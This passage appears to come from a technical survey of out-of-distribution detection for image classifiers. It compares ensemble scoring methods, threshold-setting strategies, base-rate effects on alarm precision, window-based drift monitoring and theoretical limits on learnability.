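Nearly all of these results concern new classes. *Expecting The Unexpected* introduced BROAD, a benchmark with ImageNet as the normal data and twelve OOD datasets covering five types of shift:

- new classes, from iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O
- adversarial attacks, which are small pixel changes that an algorithm chooses in order to fool a network
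- synthetic pictures of ImageNet classes, made by two image generators
- corruptions (blur, noise, snow and brightness), all at maximum strength
- pictures that contain at least two ImageNet classes.

The last type is unusual, but it can be dangerous. A network used to detect dangerous objects might label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat". The test set has 2,000 pictures of this type. On a matching set with only one ImageNet class per picture, most detectors performed close to chance, so they mainly detect the second object.

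The table gives AUROCs in per cent for a vision transformer, then for a ResNet-50. Ens-V, Ens-R and Ens-F each combine five to eight detectors.

| Detector | New classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Two classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 90.6 / 67.3 | 58.5 / 61.2 | 64.8 / 55.6 | 78.6 / 86.7 | 71.9 / 67.5 | 72.9 / 67.7 |
| ML | 95.3 / 73.7 | 59.7 / 59.6 | 66.1 / 57.7 | 83.6 / 90.9 | 71.6 / 62.8 | 75.3 / 68.9 |
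| SHE | 91.0 / 76.7 | 72.2 / 68.4 | 67.2 / 63.9 | 82.4 / 89.8 | 60.9 / 60.9 | 74.7 / 71.9 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 97.4 / 72.3 | 74.8 / 68.9 | 69.0 / 55.4 | 83.3 / 75.2 | 63.4 / 38.9 | 77.6 / 62.2 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 89.2 / 72.7 | 85.6 / 71.5 | 72.5 / 60.9 | 95.6 / 89.4 | 26.1 / 30.0 | 73.8 / 64.9 |
| Ens-V | 95.0 / 79.4 | 82.7 / 74.9 | 78.5 / 60.6 | 92.8 / 91.1 | 73.3 / 53.8 | 84.4 / 71.9 |
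| Ens-R | 95.0 / 80.4 | 80.8 / 75.2 | 76.6 / 62.4 | 92.2 / 90.6 | 74.8 / 60.8 | 83.9 / 73.9 |
| Ens-F | 95.1 / 79.2 | 79.1 / 69.3 | 75.0 / 59.9 | 91.6 / 91.6 | 72.6 / 61.4 | 82.7 / 72.3 |

Each detector used alone does badly on at least one type of shift. Mahalanobis distance over all layers detects attacks and corruptions on the transformer better than the other detectors shown, but it scores images containing two classes as more normal than ordinary images.

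To combine detectors, *Expecting The Unexpected* fits a Gaussian mixture to their scores on normal pictures. The mixture is a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped clouds, and it gives a density for any vector of scores $s$:

$$p(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{10}\pi_j\,\mathcal N(s;\mu_j,\Sigma_j).$$

The combined score is $-\log p(s)$, so a rare combination of scores is suspicious even if each score is ordinary. For example, suppose two standardised scores have a correlation of 0.9 on normal pictures. An input that scores 1.5 on one and −1.5 on the other is ordinary on each, and its scores sum to zero. But the two scores almost never differ that much on normal pictures, and a single Gaussian fitted to those pictures' scores would place the input 6.7 standard deviations from the centre.

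The mixture also treats a score as suspicious whether it is far too low or far too high, so the operator doesn't have to specify a direction. An operator with DMS-AOS and no normal data couldn't arrange this. On pictures with two classes, Ens-V gets 73.3% with the transformer, although it includes the all-layer Mahalanobis score, which gets 26.1% alone. Weak components can still lower its performance, however. On ResNet-50, it gets 53.8%, while MP alone gets 67.5%. The mixture can also flag a picture for being unusually easy to classify.

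On average, the best combination beats the best single detector by 6.9 points with the transformer and by 1.9 points with ResNet-50. The text of *Expecting The Unexpected* reports a gain of 4.0 points on ResNet-50, but that is the margin over ReAct, which scores lower than SHE in the paper's own results.

The method chose its scores without OOD data, avoiding pairs that were highly correlated on normal pictures and selecting scores that detected the network's own mistakes. It then fitted the mixture to the correctly classified pictures in a held-out set of 45,000, so it needs labels as well as images. Much of this data may be unnecessary, because a single Gaussian, which has only 44 numbers to estimate with eight scores, averaged 82.9% with the transformer and 71.9% on ResNet-50, compared with 83.7% and 73.5% for a mixture of ten.

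Ens-V takes up to 14 times as long as a forward pass. Ens-F, which combines MP, the maximum logit, energy and two Mahalanobis scores, adds only 19% to 25% to the time of a forward pass and scores less than two points below Ens-V. MP alone was better than any of the combinations at catching mistakes on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

### Multiplying detectors together

The Multi-Method Ensemble multiplies its components instead of modelling their distribution. In logarithms, the combination that Rakotoarivony uses is a sum, with higher values here meaning more normal:

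$$\ln\mathrm{MME}=\mathrm{SCALE}-\mathrm{ViM}+\ln\mathrm{fDBD}+\ln\mathrm{PCA}+\ln\mathrm{NME^{+}}+\ln\mathrm{CO^{+}}.$$

SCALE is related to ASH but rescales the features without pruning them. The PCA score depends on how well the main directions of variation in the normal data describe an input's features, and the NME⁺ score depends on how far those features are from the average features of each class. CO⁺ is 2 if the class with the nearest average is also the class with the largest logit, and 1 otherwise.

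That agreement check alone helps distinguish normal pictures from OOD ones. With a vision transformer, the two predictions agreed on 90% of ImageNet pictures but on only 43% to 66% of pictures in four OOD sets. Rakotoarivony treats this as evidence for his proof's assumption that scores vary together at least as much on normal inputs as on OOD inputs. This evidence is indirect because two methods can agree on the class without their scores varying together. He also reports covariances between six scores. Every pair had a higher covariance on normal pictures, but he averages the OOD figures over four datasets, so they don't show that the assumption holds for each dataset.

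On CIFAR-100, with the threshold set as usual to accept 95% of normal pictures, the ensemble let 29.0% of OOD pictures pass, compared with 38.4% for ViM, the next best. With the transformer on ImageNet, the ensemble improved on the best single method by only one point, from 27.1% to 26.1%. Adding GEN as a factor raised the figure to 29.8%, although GEN is a respectable detector on its own. Rakotoarivony suggests that a score without new information can break the covariance assumption. Another possible reason is that the factors are not put on a common scale, so a factor whose logarithm varies a lot gets a large weight regardless of how useful it is.

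### Adding one detector to another

Shin and Kim set the scale explicitly. They standardise two scores using correctly classified normal pictures and add them with a fixed weight:

$$S(x)=\frac{s_A(x)-\nu_A}{\tau_A}+0.5\,\frac{s_B(x)-\nu_B}{\tau_B},$$

where $\nu$ and $\tau$ are the means and standard deviations on those pictures. They paired each of 18 detectors with six strong partners (MDS++, RMDS++, ViM, KNN, GEN and ASH) on seven ImageNet networks. Adding a partner raised the AUROC on hard shifts by 1.7 to 4.9 points on average, depending on the network.

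They then replaced the partner with their own within-class score, called PLUS. They first trained a sparse autoencoder on the training pictures. This small network describes each picture's features using a few directions from a large dictionary. For each class, PLUS keeps the 16 directions that the class's pictures activate most. It then measures how far a new picture lies from the average of its predicted class along those directions, allowing for how much the class normally varies along each one. A deviation of 0.1 counts 25 times as much along a direction where the class's standard deviation is 0.02 as along one where it is 0.1.

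PLUS raised the average on hard shifts by 3.1 to 7.8 points. It also improved all 714 combined pairs of detectors to which it was added, by 1.7 to 5.1 points on average, so it seems to provide information that the existing detectors lack.

These averages include detectors that were failing badly, and almost any addition helps those. GradNorm on ViT-B/16, for example, improves by 20 points with PLUS but still reaches only 59.4%. An operator who already has a good detector gains less. On the three main networks, the best combination with PLUS beats the best single detector on hard shifts by 1.4, 3.2 and 1.9 points. The lowest FPR95 on hard shifts falls only from 63.3% to 60.8%.

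Adding PLUS sometimes made easy shifts slightly harder to detect. Across all networks, detectors and easy datasets, it improved 321 of 378 results, and none fell by more than about 1.8 points. The losses were concentrated on Textures, where only nine of the 18 detectors improved on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Shin and Kim explain that a close-up of a pure texture contains no object and deviates little along the directions that matter for the predicted class. PLUS therefore detects textures poorly, and adding it weakens a detector that already detects them well.

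Whether such a loss matters depends on the starting point. For MDS++ on ViT-B/16, PLUS gains 1.2 points on hard shifts but loses 1.0 on easy ones, and the average over all five datasets falls slightly. A weight of 0.25 keeps most of the gain on hard shifts and loses less on easy ones, but an operator would need OOD data to find the best weight for her network.

### How much of the gain comes from the sample

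The studies use normal data for quite different purposes, and some purposes need far more of it than others.

| Combination | What the combining step takes from normal data | Class labels | OOD data for choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised scores | Two numbers per score | No | No |
| Fisher with Brown's correction | The distribution of each score, plus two numbers | No | No |
| Novello and colleagues' joint methods | The joint distribution of the scores | No | Yes |
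| Gaussian mixture | Averages and covariances of the scores | Yes | No |
| Multi-Method Ensemble | Class averages and feature directions | Yes | Settings checked on test sets |
| PLUS | A dictionary, and statistics from up to 300 pictures per class | Yes | No |

Setting a score's scale takes few normal pictures. If the score is roughly bell-shaped, 50 pictures give the standard deviation to within about 10%. Skewed scores such as MP need more, but a few hundred pictures should be enough to replace the noise-based weights in 1C-Sum. The earlier rough calculation suggests that replacing them would gain about ten points on LSUN with the ImageNet ResNet-50. The batch-normalisation scores would still push the combined score in the wrong direction, which fitting a Gaussian to the scores might prevent.

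The published gains are probably larger than an operator would get from a small sample, because most of the combinations include detectors built from the full training set. In the ResNet-50 experiment by Dadalto and colleagues, means and standard deviations were enough to get 0.9 of the 1.4 points gained over MaxCos, but the 14 scores included Mahalanobis, KNN and ViM, which use the training set. None of the studies reports separate results for combining only data-free scores, scaled using normal pictures, which is the combination the operator could build.

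PLUS depends most heavily on the training data, but the operator may not need access to them. A developer who can't release the training pictures could compute the statistics PLUS uses and publish them with the weights, as long as the statistics don't reveal too much about the pictures. For 1,000 classes, the statistics take up 32 to 126 megabytes, and the autoencoder trains in under ten minutes on one graphics card.

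## Setting the threshold and reading the alarms

An operator must pick a threshold before her detector can raise an alarm, whichever scores she combines. A good AUROC doesn't help her pick one, because it depends only on how the detector ranks the inputs. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) proposes an alternative measure that penalises a detector when its normal and OOD scores lie close together. Computing it requires both normal and OOD samples, so it is more useful to researchers than to an operator without data.

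Begon and Geurts give the quartiles of several scores for a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, which show how awkward the choice is.

| Score | Normal, 25th percentile | Normal, median | Normal, 75th percentile | Tiny ImageNet, 25th percentile | Tiny ImageNet, median | Tiny ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 0.112 | 0.339 |
| ANG | 0.267 | 0.314 | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.577 | 0.657 |
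| 1C-Sum | −153.4 | −138.5 | −123.0 | −120.6 | −96.9 | −79.2 |

An MP threshold of 0.01 would flag less than a quarter of the normal pictures and more than three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet ones. Most people would more naturally guess 0.5, which flags a picture when the network is less than 50% sure of its answer. That threshold would miss more than three quarters of the Tiny ImageNet pictures.

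For 1C-Sum, the corresponding range is only −123.0 to −120.6, and the formula doesn't indicate where it lies. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a 5% false-alarm rate needs a threshold near −101, which catches a little over half of the Tiny ImageNet pictures. These numbers don't apply to other networks. A CIFAR-100 network misclassifies about a quarter of its normal test pictures and makes uncertain predictions on many more, so an MP threshold of 0.01 would probably flag a large share of the normal pictures.

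Begon and Geurts therefore advise collecting some inputs once the network is in use. They describe three ways to use those inputs to set a threshold.

### Labelling some inputs

If someone can label inputs as ID or OOD, Begon and Geurts expect a few labels to be enough, depending on how common OOD inputs are. That is about right for setting the false-alarm rate. If the operator collects 100 normal pictures and puts the threshold just below the fifth-highest score, the true false-alarm rate will be between about 2% and 9% nine times in ten. With 1,000 pictures and the fiftieth-highest score, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. Pictures from the same burst add little more information than a single picture, so the estimate is more reliable when the sample covers many cameras and nights.

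Measuring how many OOD inputs the detector misses takes far more work, because it requires finding some first. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system that starts by sending every input to a person. It lets inputs pass without review only once there are enough labelled OOD inputs to establish with confidence that at most 5% of OOD inputs would pass. After that, a person sees every flagged input and a random sample of the rest, 20% in the experiments. The random sample is needed because labels on flagged inputs alone can't show what the detector missed.

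In their simulation, people had to label 1,770 inputs before the system found a safe threshold when 20% of the stream was OOD, and 14,167 when 2.5% was. In both cases, that amounts to about 354 OOD inputs. If only 0.1% of the stream were OOD, people would have to label roughly 354,000 inputs to find that many.

*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method so that the labels also improve the score. It assumes a stored set of normal data, and its guarantee holds only while the kind of OOD input stays the same. When the kind changes, too many OOD inputs pass until the system has collected new examples.

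Labelled examples of normal data can also go out of date. Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data for a 10% false-alarm rate and measured an average rate of 19.4% on normal test data across 96 settings. Pictures labelled in June may not represent normal data in January, and an operator who recovered the training data would still have this problem.

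### Guessing the share of OOD inputs

Without labels, the operator can guess what share of the stream is OOD and flag that share of inputs with the highest scores. If she guesses 1% and the true share is 0.1%, at least nine in ten alarms are false, even if the score ranks every OOD input above every in-distribution one. If the true share is 5%, she misses at least four fifths of the OOD inputs.

An early stream that is already shifted does more lasting damage. Suppose 10% of the first month's pictures come from a camera with a fogged lens, and all of them score higher than the normal pictures. A threshold set to flag the top 5% would miss half of the fogged pictures, and it would also miss later pictures with similar scores. Recomputing the threshold every day wouldn't help, because the detector would then flag 5% of each day's pictures even if all the cameras failed.

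Balachandran offers a safer version, which needs only an upper limit on the OOD share. To keep the false-alarm rate below $\alpha$ when at most a share $\pi_{\max}$ of the stream is OOD, flag the top

$$q=\alpha\,(1-\pi_{\max}).$$

With $\alpha=5\%$ and $\pi_{\max}=10\%$, $q$ is 4.5%. Even if every flagged input were normal, they would make up at most 4.5/90, or 5%, of the normal inputs. The rule suits the data-free setting because it needs no normal sample and assumes nothing about what OOD inputs look like. The full version subtracts a margin for sampling error. At 97.5% confidence, the operator needs about 960 independent scores before she can flag any inputs, and with 10,000 scores she can flag the top 3.1%.

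The drawback is missed detections. If 10% of the stream is OOD, flagging 4.5% of the stream catches at most 45% of the OOD inputs. Without labels, some missed detections are unavoidable. Balachandran proves that a rise in the scores of normal inputs can produce the same stream as the arrival of OOD inputs that resemble the highest-scoring normal ones. A rule that limits false alarms to 10% in the first case can catch at most 69% of the OOD inputs in the second, if they make up 5% of the stream.

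### Splitting the scores into two groups

The third option is to look for two clusters of scores and set the threshold between them, at the value that minimizes the variance within each cluster. Begon and Geurts say this requires a stable OOD distribution that lies far from the normal one.

Splitting the scores into two clusters also requires OOD inputs to be common. If the stream contains only normal inputs whose scores follow a bell curve, the best split is through the middle, so the detector flags half of them. Adding 0.1% of OOD inputs barely changes this. The split would isolate them only if they scored about 26 standard deviations above the average for normal inputs. Normal inputs may also form two clusters on their own. If night pictures score higher than day pictures, the procedure could flag every night picture.

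An operator can at least plot the scores before trusting a split. If the plot shows two clear peaks, they are worth investigating, and looking at a few images from each would usually show what separates them.

### Tuning a detector without a tuning set

Some detectors have other settings to choose, such as the pruning level in ASH. Researchers usually pick these using a set of OOD images. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, replace that set with classes held out from the training data:

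1. Remove some classes at random and retrain the network on the rest.
2. Treat the removed classes as OOD and find the settings that best separate them from the others.
3. Average over many random choices of classes, and apply the resulting settings to the original network.

The method required training 50 extra networks for CIFAR-10. It needs no outside images, but it does need the training data, so an operator who has only the weights can't use it.

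Mondal and colleagues also tested two simpler substitutes for real OOD images, random noise and normal images with small adversarial changes. The noise version still needs normal validation images, because it looks for settings that separate them from noise. *Catalyst* (2026) likewise tunes its settings on normal validation images with added noise.

Tuning on noise worked poorly for detectors with several settings. VRA, which reshapes the features using three settings, had an AUROC of 71.8% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 when tuned on noise, compared with 85.7% when tuned on adversarial changes and 86.2% when tuned on held-out classes. For ASH, which has one setting, the three tuning methods differed by less than two points on every OOD set with an ImageNet ResNet-50, but by up to eight points on CIFAR-10.

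An operator who lacks the training data and has to borrow a detector's settings should prefer a detector with at most one setting, and borrow from a network and dataset like her own. She would still have to choose the threshold, because Mondal and colleagues tune only for AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a network receives 100,000 inputs a day, and 100 of them (0.1%) are OOD. The detector has a 5% false-alarm rate and catches 37% of OOD inputs, which is plausible for a hard shift. Each day it raises 37 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 0.7% of its alarms are correct.

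The general formula for the share of alarms that are right, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,d}{\pi\,d+(1-\pi)\,f},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are OOD, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. A better detection rate hardly helps here. If the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs, the precision would still be only 2%.

For half the alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.037%. Raising the threshold enough to reach that rate also loses most of the detections. If normal and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, the detector has an AUROC of 82%, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.037% it catches about two of the 100 OOD inputs.

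The effect is just as large in practice. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used jumps in share-index futures prices to detect economic announcements, and ran the same detector on three sets of candidate dates. All of its detections were correct in the set where every date had a real announcement, 91% were correct where 82% of dates had one, and 18% were correct where about 10% did.

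Combining detectors can increase the share of alarms that are false. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble with a single detector at recognising AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the ensemble's alarms would be correct, compared with 57% of the single detector's, because the ensemble's false-alarm rate was more than nine times as high.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which concerns failures of AI agents, recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alerts a team can handle. This works without any normal data. If rangers can look at 200 pictures a day, the detector flags the 200 with the highest scores. In the bell-curve example, about six of those would be OOD and the rest would be false alarms. Checking 200 random pictures a day would turn up only one OOD picture every five days,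 so the ranking helps the rangers find about 30 times as many in the same time. The operator also doesn't need to know the OOD share.

### Monitoring windows of inputs

Many small changes that are invisible in single inputs show up in an average. Suppose a shift raises the mean score by 0.2 standard deviations. As a way of recognising single shifted inputs, the score has an AUROC of only 56%. The mean of 400 independent scores, however, has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400}=0.05$ standard deviations, so the shift stands out at

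$$\frac{0.2}{0.05}=4\ \text{standard errors}.$$

An alarm set at three standard errors above the reference mean would catch 84% of such windows. At 100,000 inputs a day there are 250 windows, and the alarm would go off by chance about once every three days.

If the 400 pictures come in bursts of ten near-identical ones, they provide about as much information as 40 independent pictures, and the shift is only 1.3 standard errors.

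Windows also don't help much with rare OOD inputs. If 0.1% of inputs are OOD and score 1.3 standard deviations higher, as in the base-rate example, they raise the mean score by 0.0013 standard deviations. A window would need about nine million inputs, or three months of pictures, for that increase to reach four standard errors. Even a much larger share of OOD inputs can be hard to detect. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) compares clean windows of up to 500 inputs with windows containing 10% anomalies. The AUROC for telling them apart ranged from 51% to 97%, depending on the dataset. The method had normal data for reference.

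An operator without data has to take the reference mean from an early period and assume that period was normal. The monitor in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses the first 100 or 200 scores of the stream, although in the experiments those inputs came from a pool known to be normal. With a reference of only 400 scores, sampling error in the reference reduces the four standard errors above to 2.8.

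If the early period used as the reference was not normal, an alarm can signal a return to normal. For example, if a camera is installed with a dirty lens, the detector raises no alarm while the lens is dirty but raises one when somebody cleans it. The drift detector in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) also depended heavily on its reference. It raised no alarms on 15 fault-free streams whose level of demand matched the reference, but raised alarms on 29 of 30 fault-free streams with other levels. Stored batch-normalisation means provide a reference that doesn't depend on the early stream, but they are poor at detecting new classes.

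The choice of test also affects how often false alarms occur. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on income records with no drift. The population stability index, a common comparison of histograms, raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, and on an average of 1.6 days with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised alarms on an average of less than 0.5 days out of 30 at every sample size. Small samples explain most of the difference. With ten bins and 50 records, the index averages about 0.18 for each column of data by chance alone, just below the alarm level of 0.2.

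### Windows and single inputs compared

Almansour and Tonguz (November 2026) tested both kinds of detection on aerial photographs in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained networks on one collection and used another, UC Merced, as the shifted data, keeping only the classes that both contain. This covariate shift lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 98.2% to 84.4%.

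On single images, six detectors had AUROCs between 71.3% and 77.3% and FPR95s between 83% and 88%. Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC. Among the data-free scores, MP had an AUROC of 72.4%, the maximum logit 72.6% and ASH 71.3%. The network still classified most of the shifted images correctly, so even a perfect detector of this shift would mostly flag images that the network got right.

Almansour and Tonguz used eight statistical tests to compare the features of 16, 32 and 64-picture windows with a reference dataset. Detection generally improved with window size. The Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between two cumulative distributions, did well even with 16 pictures, while a test based on Hellinger distance often missed the shift in small windows.

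They conclude that windows generally detect shift better but take longer. This is plausible. If MP scores were bell-shaped, an AUROC of 72.4% would correspond to a rise of 0.84 standard deviations. That rise would equal 3.4 standard errors when averaged over 16 pictures and 6.7 over 64.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because the study reports window results only for shifted windows and gives no false-alarm rate for normal ones. A test that raised an alarm on every window would get a perfect detection rate. As in the NMD tests, every shifted window contained only shifted pictures. The timings also exclude the wait for a window to fill, which could be days for a quiet wildlife camera.

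### Checks before deployment

An operator can test a detector and its threshold before relying on them, without any private data:

- **Noise.** Generate several kinds, with different brightness and contrast. The detector should flag nearly all of it.
- **Blank images.** Try black, white and grey frames, as in the NINCO unit tests.
- **Corruptions.** Take public pictures of classes the network knows, then blur, darken or add noise to them in steps. Scores should rise as the damage gets worse, at least once the network starts making mistakes.
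- **Public images of unknown classes.** Compare their scores with those of public pictures of known classes. The unknown ones should usually score higher.

The last two checks go slightly beyond the strict data-free setting, but they can reveal a score that ranks inputs backwards. Failing any of the four checks is a good reason to reject a detector.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence. If the detector flags all of 300 noise images, its miss rate on that kind of noise is probably below 1%, but the result can't be used to estimate its miss rate on images of an unknown marsupial. In the 2021 tests, DMS detected noise perfectly but tended to rate Tiny ImageNet images as more familiar than in-distribution ones. For the same reason, an operator shouldn't try dozens of detectors and keep the one that does best on these checks. VRA's poor results after tuning on noise suggest that this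 could select a poor detector.

The checks also don't establish the false-alarm rate on her own cameras. Public pictures of deer may be sharper and better framed than hers, and some may have been in the training set, which would likely make the network unusually confident about them. Both differences would make the detector raise fewer false alarms in the checks than it will in use.

*DetectViT* (2026) uses public images to set its threshold for detecting backdoors. It runs 64 or 128 of them through the network and sets the alarm three standard deviations from their average score. This works because an ordinary public image doesn't contain the hidden trigger, whatever it shows. The method doesn't suit distribution shift, because most public images are themselves OOD, and a threshold that accepts nearly all of them would accept much of what the operator wants to catch.

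## How far such detectors support safe deployment

A detector can pass every check an operator runs before deployment and still miss an important shift. More testing would help, but any detector has theoretical limits when nobody knows in advance what the out-of-distribution inputs look like.

### What normal data alone can teach

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) refines a pessimistic theorem that Fang and colleagues published in 2022. In this theory, a learner is given samples from the distribution of normal inputs and must then separate normal inputs from OOD inputs of a kind it has never seen. The learner is also given the possible pairs of normal and OOD distributions, but not the actual pair.

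Fang and colleagues showed that perfect detection is impossible if the same input can come from both distributions. A pitch-black frame, for instance, could come from a working camera on a moonless night or from a covered one. They also showed that even without such overlap, a detector that must choose from a limited family of rules can fall short of perfect detection.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that a finite set of normal and out-of-distribution (OOD) samples isn't enough to train a detector whose possible rules are unrestricted. Any such set fits many pairs of distributions, and an input in a gap between the samples could be normal under one pair and OOD under another. The learner needs a further assumption about how the two kinds of input are arranged.

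The table shows which assumptions are sufficient. "Learnable" means that, with high probability, the learner can get as close to perfect as required after a finite number of samples. The last column shows whether that number can be known in advance.

| Assumption | Learnable | Sample size known in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and OOD inputs never overlap | No | No |
| They are always more than a fixed distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if normal inputs fit in a region of known size |
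| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| They never overlap, and normal inputs fill a region without dents or holes | Not in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, and the normal distribution has a density | Yes | No |

Under the second assumption, a detector can work by accepting any input within τ of a normal sample. Suppose τ is 1, normal inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, OOD inputs are always more than 1 away from that range, and the samples are 2, 5 and 8. The detector accepts 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. It raises a false alarm at 3.5, but it never accepts an OOD input, and more samples will close the gaps. For images, closing them could take an enormous number of samples, because the space to fill grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

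An operator without the training data still has the network's weights. The impossibility results apply to her too, because somebody with the data could train the same network and compute the same scores, but the positive results may not, because they rely on samples she doesn't have. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors succeed because real data have favourable properties, such as a gap between normal and OOD inputs in the features of a suitably trained network. The success of her detector therefore depends on whether an ordinary classifier's features contain such a gap.

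### Whether a classifier learns what a detector needs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that feature-based and logit-based detectors should not be expected to reliably identify inputs from a different distribution, because neither measures the probability that an input came from one. Feature-based scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, and logit-based scores measure how unsure the network is between its classes. A network trained to tell cats from dogs only has to learn features that differ between cats and dogs. If an aeroplane has a feature that the network associates with dogs, the network may confidently call it a dog, although it looks nothing like one.

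Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes: aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It classified 95% of test pictures correctly. Its features for dogs, which it hadn't been trained on, overlapped almost entirely with its features for cats, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks hadn't required any feature that separates cats from dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.

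Li and colleagues then tried to measure how much information larger networks lose. For several ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the last-layer features of both normal and OOD images, which no real operator could do. The classifier still couldn't clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD. Even with features from a very large pretrained transformer, its AUROC was more than five points short of 100%. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong. A non-linear classifier might do better on the same features, and a detector that uses earlier layers might have access to information that the last layer has lost.

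A second difficulty is choosing which features to use. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist.

Even a perfect model of the normal data wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the ideal score also depends on the density of OOD inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging the inputs least likely under the true curve for normal inputs, which are those farthest from 0, gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging the largest values gives 92.1%. If the OOD curve were centred on −2 instead, the second rule's AUROC would fall to 7.9%, while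 the first's would stay at 85.5%.

The argument proves that training a classifier doesn't guarantee useful features, but not that useful features are rare. A network with a thousand classes needs far more varied features than one that separates cats from dogs. Even the ten-class networks in the 2021 study distinguished most Tiny ImageNet pictures from normal ones.

*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites research finding that classifiers trained without special constraints can lose the information that sets out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs apart. But it also cites research finding that a linear classifier trained on a layer's features detects OOD inputs better when those features cluster more tightly by class, and classification training encourages such clustering.

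Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) largely agrees with Li and colleagues, but it found that the OOD set of one hard-shift benchmark included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### Training without labels

Training with class labels may make a network ignore whatever doesn't separate the classes. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that training without labels can fail in a similar way.

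Suppose a picture consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network's training task depends only on $x_1$, while the class depends only on $x_2$. If the network's representation $z$ keeps no more than the task needs, it contains no information about the second part:

$$I(x_2;z)=0.$$

A network might learn to match two altered versions of the same photograph of a face by recognising the person, without learning anything about the expression. If the classes are expressions, no detector that uses only $z$ can then tell a new class from a known one. Choosing the training pictures by class doesn't help, because this leaves the distribution of $x_1$ unchanged.

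To test for this, Yang and colleagues introduced "adjacent" OOD detection, in which the known and unknown data overlap as much as possible in everything except class. They randomly held out a quarter of a dataset's classes as OOD, trained on the rest, and repeated this three times. The table gives AUROCs in per cent. SimCLR trains a network to match altered versions of the same picture, and CLIPN is a vision-language detector that uses class names.

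| Method | Facial expressions | Car models | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP, network trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR with Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| CLIPN, best version on cars and food | 44.2 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

CLIPN does well on cars and food, probably because the captions it learned from often name car models and dishes. It does badly on facial expressions, where a caption with the word "angry" might describe a picture of a fist.

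The theorem's conditions are strict, and real networks keep some information that their training task doesn't need. SimCLR did reasonably well when Yang and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes look less alike. But the result favours an operator who has downloaded an ordinary classifier, since MP needs no data and benefits from the labels used in training. MP's FPR95s of 81% to 89% are still poor, and a new species appearing in front of a familiar camera is much like an adjacent shift.

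### Different inputs with the same score

A score can also lose information that the network keeps. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that any single score that can be the same for different inputs leaves some shifts undetectable.

Suppose a camera produces four pictures equally often, and a detector gives two of them a score of 1 and the other two a score of 2. If the camera starts producing only one picture from each pair, equally often, half the pictures still score 1 and half still score 2. No threshold, average or statistical test based on this score alone can detect the change, however many pictures the operator collects. The proof constructs such shifts by making some inputs more common and others with the same score less common. It shows that undetectable shifts exist, but it doesn't show that they are likely in practice.

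1C-Sum also has this weakness because it is a single number. Two inputs with scores of (1, 5) and (5, 1) have the same sum, but an operator who keeps the two scores separate can tell them apart. Keeping scores separate leaves fewer shifts undetectable, though some will remain so as long as different pictures can share all 14 values.

Such detectors may also help identify the kind of shift. An operator needs to know this because a dirty lens needs cleaning, while a new species may call for retraining. Jaziri and colleagues found that several detectors separated OOD inputs from CIFAR-10 well but gave similar scores to very different kinds of OOD input. Their method measures several properties with a diffusion model, which must be trained on normal data.

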